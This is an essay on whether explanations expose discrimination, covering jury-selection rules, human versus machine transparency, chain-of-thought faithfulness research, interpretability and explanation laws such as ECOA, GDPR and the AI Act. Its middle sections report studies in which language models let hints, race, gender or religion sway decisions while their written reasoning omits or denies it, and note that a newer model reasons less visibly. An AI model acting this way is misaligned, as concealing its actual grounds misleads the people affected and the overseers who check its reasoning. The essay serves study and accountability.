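The law professor Krieger had already argued that many biased employment decisions result from ordinary errors in the way people categorise one another, not from a discriminatory motive. A court that looks for such a motive will miss these decisions.

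Washington State adopted this approach for jury selection in 2018. Under its General Rule 37, a judge must refuse a lawyer's strike against a juror if an objective observer *could* view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The judge does not have to find that the lawyer discriminated on purpose. The rule defines the observer as someone who knows that unconscious bias has kept people off juries.

The rule also presumes that certain common reasons for striking a juror are invalid, including having had contact with the police, distrusting them, having a close relationship with someone who has been arrested, receiving state benefits and living in a high-crime neighbourhood. None of these reasons is explicitly about race, but prosecutors had often given them for striking minority jurors. The lender's districts are a similar kind of reason. A lawyer who says that a juror was inattentive or had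 a bad attitude must give the judge and the other side a chance to confirm it.

California passed a similar law in 2020, which has applied to criminal trials since January 2022. The judge must decide whether there is a substantial likelihood that an objectively reasonable person would view race, or another protected characteristic, as a factor in the objection to a juror. Some reasons are presumptively invalid, and a lawyer who gives one must show by clear and convincing evidence that it is unrelated to the juror's group and bears on the juror's ability to be fair. These reasons include personal appearance, so under this law the prosecutor in *Purkett* would have to defend his objection to long hair and a beard.

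These rules also block some honest strikes. A prosecutor may sincerely think that someone who distrusts the police will not believe a police witness, and may strike White and Black jurors alike for it. She now loses some of those strikes. The loss is real but modest, because she can still ask the judge to remove anyone who cannot be impartial. Judges also have less reason to hesitate before refusing a strike, because a refusal no longer implies that the prosecutor is a liar or a racist.

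Courts have used the new powers. In 2022, for example, Washington's supreme court overturned a conviction because an objective observer could have seen race as a factor in a strike. Such rulings are evidence that complaints now have a better chance, but not that lawyers have become less biased or juries more representative. Lawyers may learn to give reasons that are not on the list. In 2022, Arizona avoided that problem by abolishing peremptory challenges, as Marshall had recommended.

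### When having to answer for a decision helps

People at one large American company seem to have made fairer pay decisions once they had to answer for them. Emilio Castilla studied almost 9,000 employees of the company, which linked pay rises to performance ratings. Women, ethnic minorities and employees born abroad had been getting smaller rises than White American men with the same ratings. The company then made particular people responsible for pay decisions and gave senior managers information about how rises compared across the firm. Castilla reported in 2015 that the gaps had shrunk. He compared the company before and after the change, without a second company as a control, so something else may have contributed.

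Managers at this company had to answer to someone who could see many decisions at once, while the judge in a *Batson* hearing usually sees a few strikes in one trial. Timing probably matters too. In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. People who learn this only after committing themselves tend to look for arguments that they were right. A prosecutor who hears an objection to a strike has already committed himself, though an experienced one will have expected the objection.

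### Are people any more transparent than machines?

Defenders of opaque AI often cite this kind of psychology to argue that critics hold machines to a double standard. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues give the example of Mary, who says she stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house. Her explanation is useful, but it does not describe what happened in her brain, and judges explain themselves in the same way. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they object to rules that demand an account of a machine's inner workings, since a short list of the factors that counted most would match what people provide. They think the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine decides.

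Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that having to justify oneself to a group makes people reason better. They cite an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. Saying "because I have to make copies" worked better than giving no reason, although it is not much of a reason. This was true when the person had five pages to copy but not when she had twenty, so people may accept empty reasons mainly when little is at stake. *Purkett* supports Zerilli and colleagues better, because a great deal was at stake and the Supreme Court still did not require a plausible reason.

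*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) goes further, suggesting that algorithms can make discrimination easier to find. People may not know why they chose as they did, but it is much easier to discover the basis of an algorithm's choices. The lender's regulator could run the old model on all 1,000 applicants again, changing only their districts. Nobody can do that with a loan officer, who would remember the applicants and know that someone was watching.

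Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that the comparison with people leaves out what they do after giving a reason. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience has committed herself to that reason. If she hires an equally inexperienced person the next day, colleagues will criticise her, so she has an incentive to act consistently with what she said. Even if her explanation was wrong about the first decision, it can therefore become a good guide to later ones.

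A post-hoc explanation of a model has no such effect. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. Because ethnicity and age are correlated in the records, a separate program wrongly attributes the predictions to age. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, because the program that produces it cannot change how the system decides. Peters adds that people may trust such explanations too much, because they are used to people who try to act on the reasons they give. A language model that writes out its reasons before it answers raises different questions.

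Later choice-blindness experiments support part of this. When people saw the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had been tricked into defending. In another experiment, researchers gave people false feedback about their own political opinions. Many accepted it, and their opinions were still shifted a week later, especially if they had given reasons for the opinion they had not originally held. So giving a reason can shape people's later choices and opinions, even when the reason came from a trick. Giving a prejudiced reason would presumably shape them just as much as giving a fair one.

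The hiring experiments do not refute Peters, since participants made only one hiring decision and so had no chance to be inconsistent. The finding about committing to criteria in advance favours his view. But people can keep a vague commitment without changing how they decide. A manager who promises to hire "the best person for the job" can still value education more in one decision and experience more in the next.

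The jury evidence is harder for Peters to explain. He expects self-regulation to work best where other people check the reasons, and gives judicial decisions as an example. Yet prosecutors in Philadelphia and North Carolina struck Black jurors about twice as often as others, even though prosecutors give their reasons in open court, in front of an opponent who wants to find fault with them. Peters also infers that people mostly live up to their stated reasons because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. California courts also seldom found fault with prosecutors' reasons, but a more likely explanation there is that the law made fault very hard to prove.

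Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent than those of machines, and he accepts that weakness of will and absorbed stereotypes can override a person's commitments. That claim holds up, and it refutes the view that people and machines are always equally opaque. But he compares a single person with a single system. The lender's managers are people too, and if they had to publish the model's rule and follow it, their commitment could govern the model much as a recruiter's commitment governs her decisions.

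Even if people and machines should meet the same standard, the one we usually apply to people is a poor one to copy. Foster spent almost thirty years under a death sentence while courts accepted the prosecutor's reasons. If human explanations can fail that badly, we should raise the standard for prosecutors rather than lower it for software.

Keeping one's word doesn't guarantee fairness either. A loan officer might write "too many people in your district have defaulted" on one refusal and apply that reason to every later application. She would be as predictable as Peters could want, but she would decline the same 60 people as the model.

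## Do language models state the reasons that moved them?

Suppose the lender replaces its loan officers with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model reads each application, makes the decision, and writes any refusal letter. An applicant in group B might be told that her debts are too high for her income. The model writes this explanation itself, without the separate program needed for the post-hoc explanations Peters criticised, and the result reads like something a careful officer would write.

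A language model that writes a letter refusing a loan could have written an equally convincing one approving it. Engineers train the model, a neural network, to continue text, mostly text that people wrote, so it has learned what a good reason for refusing a loan looks like. It can produce such a reason without having any access to how it reached its decision. Inside the network, the application becomes long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through many layers of calculation before each word comes out. The applicant's district could alter those numbers and change the decision without appearing in the letter.

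Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can affect the answer because the model processes it when producing the answer. If a model works out an applicant's debt-to-income ratio in writing, it probably uses the result. But other influences can also affect the decision, or the reasoning itself. For example, the model might call the same ratio "worrying" for one applicant and "manageable" for another.

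### Changing one fact

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible if it convinces people. Nobody has a correct account of the reasoning to compare an explanation with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. In a paired test like the regulator's, they change one fact in the input, such as the name on a CV. If the decision changes, they check whether the explanation mentions that fact.

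In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. One was an intelligent and compassionate man of 54, and the other was a woman of 26 who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations still never mentioned gender, and one credited her with the experience that comes with age, although the model had usually not chosen the 54-year-old when he was a man.

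*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and colleagues, gave an early demonstration that models can omit what influenced their answers when they explain them. The researchers nudged models towards particular answers, for instance by making "A" the correct answer to every worked example, or by adding that the user thought a certain answer was right. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the nudge, and instead argued for the wrong answer on other grounds. In a separate test with ambiguous stories about two people from different social groups, the models often gave the stereotypical answer and rationalised it without mentioning the stereotype, as people also do.

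Matton and colleagues turn the test into a score. For each fact in a question, they estimate how much changing it shifts the model's answers, and how often the explanations imply that it mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two:

faithfulness = correlation(effect of each fact, how often explanations cite it)

A score of 1 means that explanations cite facts in proportion to their influence. As an invented example, suppose two models make identical loan decisions.

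| Fact changed | Change in approval rate (points) | Cited by first model | Cited by second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 90% | 90% |
| District | 25 | 0% | 80% |
| Savings | 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Purpose of loan | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| **Faithfulness** | | **0.32** | **0.89** |

The first model scores badly because its explanations never mention the district. But a low score could equally come from a harmless overemphasis on savings, so Matton and colleagues think it is at least as important to know which influential facts the explanations omit. An employer who knows that gender influences a model's answers without appearing in its explanations can stop using the model to compare men with women.

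### Is an incomplete reason an unfaithful one?

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, repeated this kind of test on models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), they added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers have also documented reasoning models that denied seeing any hint while using it.

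A larger test gave more encouraging results for anyone who can read the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers, each influenced by a misleading hint, from 12 openly available reasoning models. In 55.4% of cases the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the final answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. Someone who read only the final answers would have missed the hint about two-thirds of the time. The applicant is normally in that position, because the lender sends her the letter and keeps the reasoning. The two studies used different models and hints, so the gap between these figures and Anthropic's does not show that models now disclose hints more often.

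One objection to all these tests is that their standard is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any short account of a long calculation leaves things out, and a letter that names three of the 200 facts a model used is incomplete rather than false.

This is a good reply to the question of whether the written reasoning affects the decision at all. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether she was treated fairly, because the omission can hide the bias, as it did with the lender's income rule.

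### The same CV under different names

Models don't seem to disclose their reasons any more fully in hiring, a serious decision, than in quiz questions with artificial hints. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

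The models showed almost no bias in the simple version of the test, which earlier researchers had used. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White candidates and women over men.

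The gaps were about as large after the researchers removed the language about diversity from Meta's careers page, which had been an obvious possible cause. When asked to reason before deciding, three leading commercial models had no measurable racial bias with Meta's details alone, but the bias came back when the researchers added the 10% limit.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' justifications for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and with another model, and found none. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it was 10 to 11 points more likely to interview Black and female candidates. For 63 CVs, its decision flipped when the name changed. In these cases its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, and it gave neutral-sounding grounds for both decisions.

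Some of those flips may have been due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence about faithfulness. Suppose changing the name flips 14 decisions in 100, 12 in favour of the Black candidate and two in favour of the White one. Chance should produce about as many flips in each direction, so perhaps two of the 12 were also due to chance. The name would then account for about ten flips, but we couldn't tell which ten. The test can therefore show that a model's reasons hide the influence of race across many CVs, but it can rarely prove this in the case of any one rejected candidate.

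No employer chose this bias, and the instructions forbade it, though some readers may mind it less because it favours groups that employers have often discriminated against. An employer that wanted to favour under-represented candidates could argue for the policy in public and hear objections. With this bias, managers would unknowingly apply such a policy, and each rejected candidate would get a respectable reason unrelated to it.

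### Biases that nobody thought to look for

Karvonen and Marks tested race and gender because those were the obvious candidates. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for biases. One language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might sway a decision. For each feature, a model writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. The researchers give both versions to the model under test. They report a feature as an unmentioned bias if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning mentions it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped between versions.

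One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Adding a sentence about the applicant's religion to loan applications raised Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate for members of minority religions by 3.7 percentage points. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model called the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable concern in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other. It cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped.

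In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without saying so, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. Most of these effects were between 3 and 5 points. The search also found biases that earlier researchers had not tested for. When deciding on loans, Google's Gemma 3 27B was 4.8 points more likely to approve applicants whose English seemed proficient, and 4.4 points more likely to approve applications written in a formal tone. Neither proficiency nor tone is a protected characteristic, but fluent English could easily be a proxy for national origin.

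Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to others to judge whether a particular shift is unfair. Their method relies on language models to write the paired applications, and a rewrite can change more than the intended feature. They discarded 42% of the proposed features for that reason. To test the method, they planted secret biases in a model and found 85% of them.

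The count probably makes the models look better than they are, because Arcuschin and colleagues treat a feature as mentioned even when the reasoning dismisses it as irrelevant. A model that wrote "religion played no part in this decision" while favouring one religion would therefore pass, even though its explanation would be misleading. The method also misses reasoning that cites a proxy, such as a hobby or a club, instead of the group itself.

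xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic factors far more openly than the other models. On one race-related feature, it mentioned the subject in its reasoning in 67.5% of ordinary responses, compared with 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes cited an applicant's background as a point in favour, while in lending it described such facts as irrelevant. Grok had no unmentioned biases in admissions, but Arcuschin and colleagues note that the underlying biases were still there. Disclosing a bias lets people object to it, but does not help applicants who are not allowed to read the reasoning.

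### Which way does the bias run?

Language models do not always favour women and minorities. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate each candidate's salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 1% to 2.8%. Besides changing the name, title and pronouns, the researchers described the men in words such as "decisive" and the women in words such as "empathetic". When they used the same descriptions for both in a sample of 300 CVs, some models still gave the male versions higher salaries, but others did not.

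In the same study, the models' written recommendations described women as warmer and men as more assertive. Most of that difference came from the adjectives the researchers had put in the CVs. A recruiter who checked the recommendations for bias could therefore find a difference in tone that mostly reflects the wording of the CVs, and learn nothing about the salaries.

The direction of bias also varies between models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, 24,024 pairs of applications and found that it had reversed between generations. Models that favoured White-sounding names also tended to favour male ones. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the design of an audit can shift the results about as much as the candidates' demographics do. So a lender that audited last year's model knows little about this year's,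 and it may learn little from a test with bare CVs about how a model behaves with the lender's own instructions.

### Reasons that make no difference

The tests so far check for influences that explanations leave out, but an explanation can also cite a reason that had no effect on the decision. A candidate who reads in a rejection letter that she lacks management experience may spend two years getting some, so it matters whether that experience would have changed the decision.

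Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested whether models state the reasons that moved them. Small models had to choose which of several short encyclopedia entries answered a question. When a model rejected an entry because it lacked some fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. The control was an irrelevant sentence of similar length. With three models choosing among four entries, supplying the missing fact moved the choice significantly more than the irrelevant sentence did. The result did not hold with three other models, or when the original three chose among six entries. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the entry already contained the supposedly missing fact.

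Choosing an encyclopedia entry is very different from choosing an employee, and larger models may do better. Other evidence suggests that explanations from good models carry information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether other AI models could better predict a model's answers to related questions when given its explanation of an earlier answer. Explanations improved the predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the mistakes. An observer who would otherwise get 30 predictions in 100 wrong would get about 20 wrong with the explanations.

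This is good evidence that stated reasons are not pure invention. But the lender's income rule would pass the same test, even though it is wrong about the 60 applicants in group B.

In medicine, a model's reasoning can be flawed even when its decision is right. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams and found that their reasoning was often less faithful for correct answers than for wrong ones. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025) changed only the patient's pronouns and found cases where the diagnosis stayed the same but the reasoning shifted. Decisions can also be biased. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study in which adding a patient's demographic details changed 20.3% of six models' answers to exam questions, though some of those changes may have been medically justified.

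An outcome audit that compared only diagnoses would miss the shifts in reasoning, which can still harm patients. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model told about a patient's background may add assumptions about her lifestyle, her tolerance of pain or whether she will take her medicine. If these assumptions end up in her notes, the next doctor may act on them.

### Looking inside the model

An influence that the written reasons leave out should still be somewhere in the model's activations. Interpretability researchers have long hoped to decode the activations completely, by breaking a network into parts that people can understand and working out how the parts produce its behaviour, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has moved away from this goal towards work that can help with safety within about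 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, as Smith and co-authors describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most of the individual units even in very large models, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly for fixable reasons. Even if that is right, a lender who knew what each unit responds to would still need to know how millions of them combined to refuse one loan.

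A less ambitious approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a model. The first writes a description of a set of activations, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. During training, the first copy earns a higher reward the more accurate the reconstruction is, so it learns to include as much of the original information as possible.

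The method can reveal what a model has inferred about a person. Its descriptions included users' gender and occupation when the model could guess them from context. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty examples in the training data. A lender could look for similar guesses about an applicant's ethnicity or religion that do not appear in the letter.

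Descriptions of a model's activations are also explanations, and they can be wrong. For a passage about a royal dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the passage never mentions. Training rewards descriptions from which the activations can be rebuilt, and a false detail on the right theme may be good enough for that. The descriptions are also incomplete. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals, and an influence that changes four decisions in 100 could lie in the rest.

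A model can represent a fact without using it to decide. A model that reads "Mrs" at the top of an application has to keep track of gender to write "she" in the letter. Finding gender in its activations is therefore not evidence of discrimination. To show that gender affected the decision, someone has to apply the one-fact test inside the model, by changing the activations that represent gender and seeing whether the decision changes.

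Karvonen and Marks did this, and reduced the bias at the same time. They took the model's average activations for text about White people and about Black people, and used the difference between them to define a direction, *u*. How far any set of activations *v* points in that direction is a single number, *v·u*. They then moved that number to the midpoint between the two groups, *b*, and left everything else as it was:

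v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

If the number averages 3 for one group and 7 for the other, every applicant gets a 5. The researchers made the same change for gender. In the four openly available models they modified, the gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, and the drop was small for most models.

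The edit also helped to identify a proxy. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from some CVs and added membership of an alumni group, either from a historically Black university such as Howard or from a mostly White one such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from Black universities. This bias shrank when the researchers neutralised a direction they had found using descriptions of people's race, so the models had apparently been treating the university as a sign of race rather than responding to its reputation. A regulator could run the same test on the lender's model. If neutralising the activity related to group membership removed the penalty for living in certain districts, that would be strong evidence that the model was using district as a stand-in for the group. A refusal letter that cited past defaults could not show whether it was.

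An edit like this works only on characteristics that somebody has thought to measure, and Karvonen and Marks tested it on only two races and two genders. Such an edit is also not always desirable, because forcing a clinical model to treat races identically can make it ignore medically relevant facts, as *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) notes.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but considers these tools not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The need for them may be growing. Most of the bias studies above tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Lindsey reports that the more recent Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with this ability can leave more of how it reached a decision out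 of its chain of thought.

A lender that rents a commercial model over the internet sees only the model's text output. It can run the one-fact test by submitting paired applications, but it cannot inspect or edit the model's activations. The lender, its regulator and the applicants would all have to rely on the company that built the model for evidence from activations.

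## What do laws that require explanations achieve?

A lender that rents its model from another company usually still has a legal duty to tell applicants something about its decisions. American lenders must give the main reasons for a refusal. In the European Union (EU), people can ask how an automated decision about them was made. Under discrimination law, lenders generally have to justify their decisions only if their figures show a disparity between groups. These laws differ in what the lender must say, who hears it, and whether anyone can find out if it is false.

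We can compare them by following one of the 60 qualified applicants in group B, whom the lender declined because of her district.

### A reason for every refusal

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that turns down a consumer must either give its specific reasons or tell the consumer that he can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and must not leave out a principal reason. If a lender rejects an applicant because of the age of his car, the notice must say so, even if the connection to repayment is unclear. The regulation, as quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, adds that the lender can't just say an applicant failed to reach its qualifying score.

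This duty is stricter than a demand for high fidelity, because the lender's explanation must be correct for the individual applicant. The lender's published income rule matches 94% of its decisions, but the lender still could not lawfully give it as the reason for refusing this woman, because her income was not the reason.

But the notice can be very short, and the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary lets a lender write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so "district of residence" would probably be enough. She would learn which fact about her mattered, but not why the lender cares about it or that it kept 59 other people in her group from getting a loan.

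Lenders also have some choice in how they pick the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. In this invented scorecard, the two methods rank her reasons differently.

| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
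|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 42 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| District | 5 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Savings | 10 | 13 | 3 | 22 | 12 |

The first method ranks the district first by a wide margin. The second ranks income first, and someone who read that list would probably try to earn more. The district should appear on both lists, since the lender may not omit a principal reason and the commentary treats up to four reasons as helpful. A neural network has no points to compare, so a lender that uses one may have to rely on a method such as SHAP, whose lists can change from one run to the next. The law requires the lender to give the actual reasons, but it gives the applicant no way to check whether she has received them.

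### A justification once the figures look bad

If a rejected job candidate in the United States shows that a hiring test excludes one group much more than another, the employer must show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer can still lose if an equally good test would have excluded fewer people.

Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the credit act, contained a similar "effects test". Once someone had proved the gap between groups A and B, the lender would have had to show that using districts met a legitimate business need, and that it could not meet that need as well in a less harmful way. Its opponents could have asked whether repayment records predicted defaults just as well. The lender's justification would have been close to the normative explanation Vredenburgh wants, with the advantage that its opponents had a motive to look for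 flaws in it.

The disparate-impact test was hard to use because Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking applicants for personal loans about their race, so regulators and researchers often had to estimate it from surnames and addresses. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has now removed the test from the regulation, though it acknowledged that most of the about 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists the rule's other principal changes as a narrower ban on discouraging applicants and new limits on special credit programmes run by for-profit lenders. It does not list the refusal notice among them.

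The courts may still restore the test. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May, but they did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, the losing side will probably appeal, and the Supreme Court may well side with the bureau because the credit act lacks the wording that usually supports claims of disparate impact. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought the separate October lawsuit that Rouzer reports.

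For now, the lender still gives the applicant "district" as a reason, but federal credit law no longer requires it to justify how its use of districts affects group B.

EU law still requires a justification, and one of its leading cases is about a district. In a mostly Roma neighbourhood of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, an electricity company put its meters six or seven metres up on pylons, where nobody could read them. It put them at ordinary height elsewhere, and cited tampering as the reason for the difference. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the neighbourhood and was not Roma, complained. In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that the practice could be ethnic discrimination, and that the company could not defend it merely by claiming that the tampering was common knowledge. If group B were an ethnic group, a European lender could expect similar questions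 about its districts.

A person needs some evidence of a pattern before a court will ask these questions. A German company twice turned down Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, and she wanted to know whether it had hired someone else. The Court decided in 2012 that she had no right to this information, but that a company's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence of discrimination. This gives a company a reason to answer even when no law requires it to.

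### The right to meaningful information

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. Where a company relies on a contract or on consent to make such a decision, the person affected can contest it, give their view and ask for a human to step in. Articles 13 to 15 require the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", both at the outset and on request.

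Lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in the law's non-binding preamble. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not. They thought companies had to describe how a system works in general, but not why it made a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that it should at least let her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation are separate, because someone who knows how a system works and what data it received can often tell why it produced its output.

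In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reached much the same conclusion as Selbst and Powles. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check had found her too great a risk. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, how the check worked. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The explanation was of little use to her because it did not fit the decision.

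An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken the law. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, and the city refused because it thought the company had already told her enough. She went back to court, and that court referred the case to the EU judges, who answered in February 2025.

They held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The explanation must be concise and show which of the person's data the system used. A company can't excuse itself by saying its system is too complicated.

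The word "actually" would exclude the lender's income rule. But the Court added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. Bob's advice to Alice to earn more and work for two more years was also true and easy to understand. The Court does not say which counterfactual a company must choose, so the ruling protects better against false explanations than against true but selectively chosen ones.

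It also leaves most of the checking to officials. An expert in the Austrian case had proposed giving CK other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could see whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not give her a general right to such a list. If a company claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria had normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, which the Court ruled was not allowed.

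In the 2023 SCHUFA case, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the Court ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the right might have been easy to avoid, because the lender could blame the scoring company and the scoring company could reply that the lender had made the decision. But Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer really weighs up the application herself.

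### A newer right with an uncertain start

The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part. Under *Article 86*, someone can ask for an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if the decision seriously affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The lender would therefore have to explain the model's role in a refusal even if an officer had approved that refusal.

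It is unclear whether she can use this right yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for systems such as credit scoring moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

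The article that gives people a right to an explanation is in a different chapter from those requirements, and *Article 113*, which sets the dates, doesn't postpone it. On the face of it, then, the right has applied since 2 August. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, also says that dates stay the same for obligations the amendment does not specifically address. But the delayed sections include the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover until December 2027.

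The applicant could reply that the lawmakers named the sections they wanted to postpone and left this one out. Her reading seems slightly better, but she might have to go to court to establish it. She might also never think to ask, because the delayed sections include the duty to tell people that such a system helped make a decision about them.

Another amendment may help group B more. It allows lenders, not only developers of high-risk systems, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A European lender could therefore draw up the table of approvals that shows the effect of its districts, but the amendment does not require it to show applicants the results.

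### What the applicant would learn

The table assumes that each law applies to her and that the lender obeys it.

| Law | What the lender would tell her | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
| US refusal notice | "District of residence" | A regulator, or a court if she sues |
| US effects test, until July 2026 | Nothing at first; a business case for using districts if someone proved the gap | The people suing, and the court |
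| GDPR | Which of her data the model used, and how her district affected the result | A data protection authority or a court |
| AI Act, Article 86 | What part the model played, and that her district was a main element | An authority or a court, once the right clearly applies |

An explanation of why a lender refused an applicant would not show her how it had treated one group compared with another. The effects test relied on that comparison, but it did not entitle her to know why she was refused. American credit law was stronger when it had both the effects test and a right to an explanation, because an applicant could learn from a notice what to complain about, and the figures for the two groups could force the lender to defend it.

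### Warnings about a secret score

Eric Loomis had neither an adequate explanation of his risk scores nor useful figures about them. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged him with driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting, but pleaded guilty to fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him high risk on all three of its measures of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

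Loomis could see his scores and the answers that went into them. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not see how the program had weighed those answers. He argued that he could not tell whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

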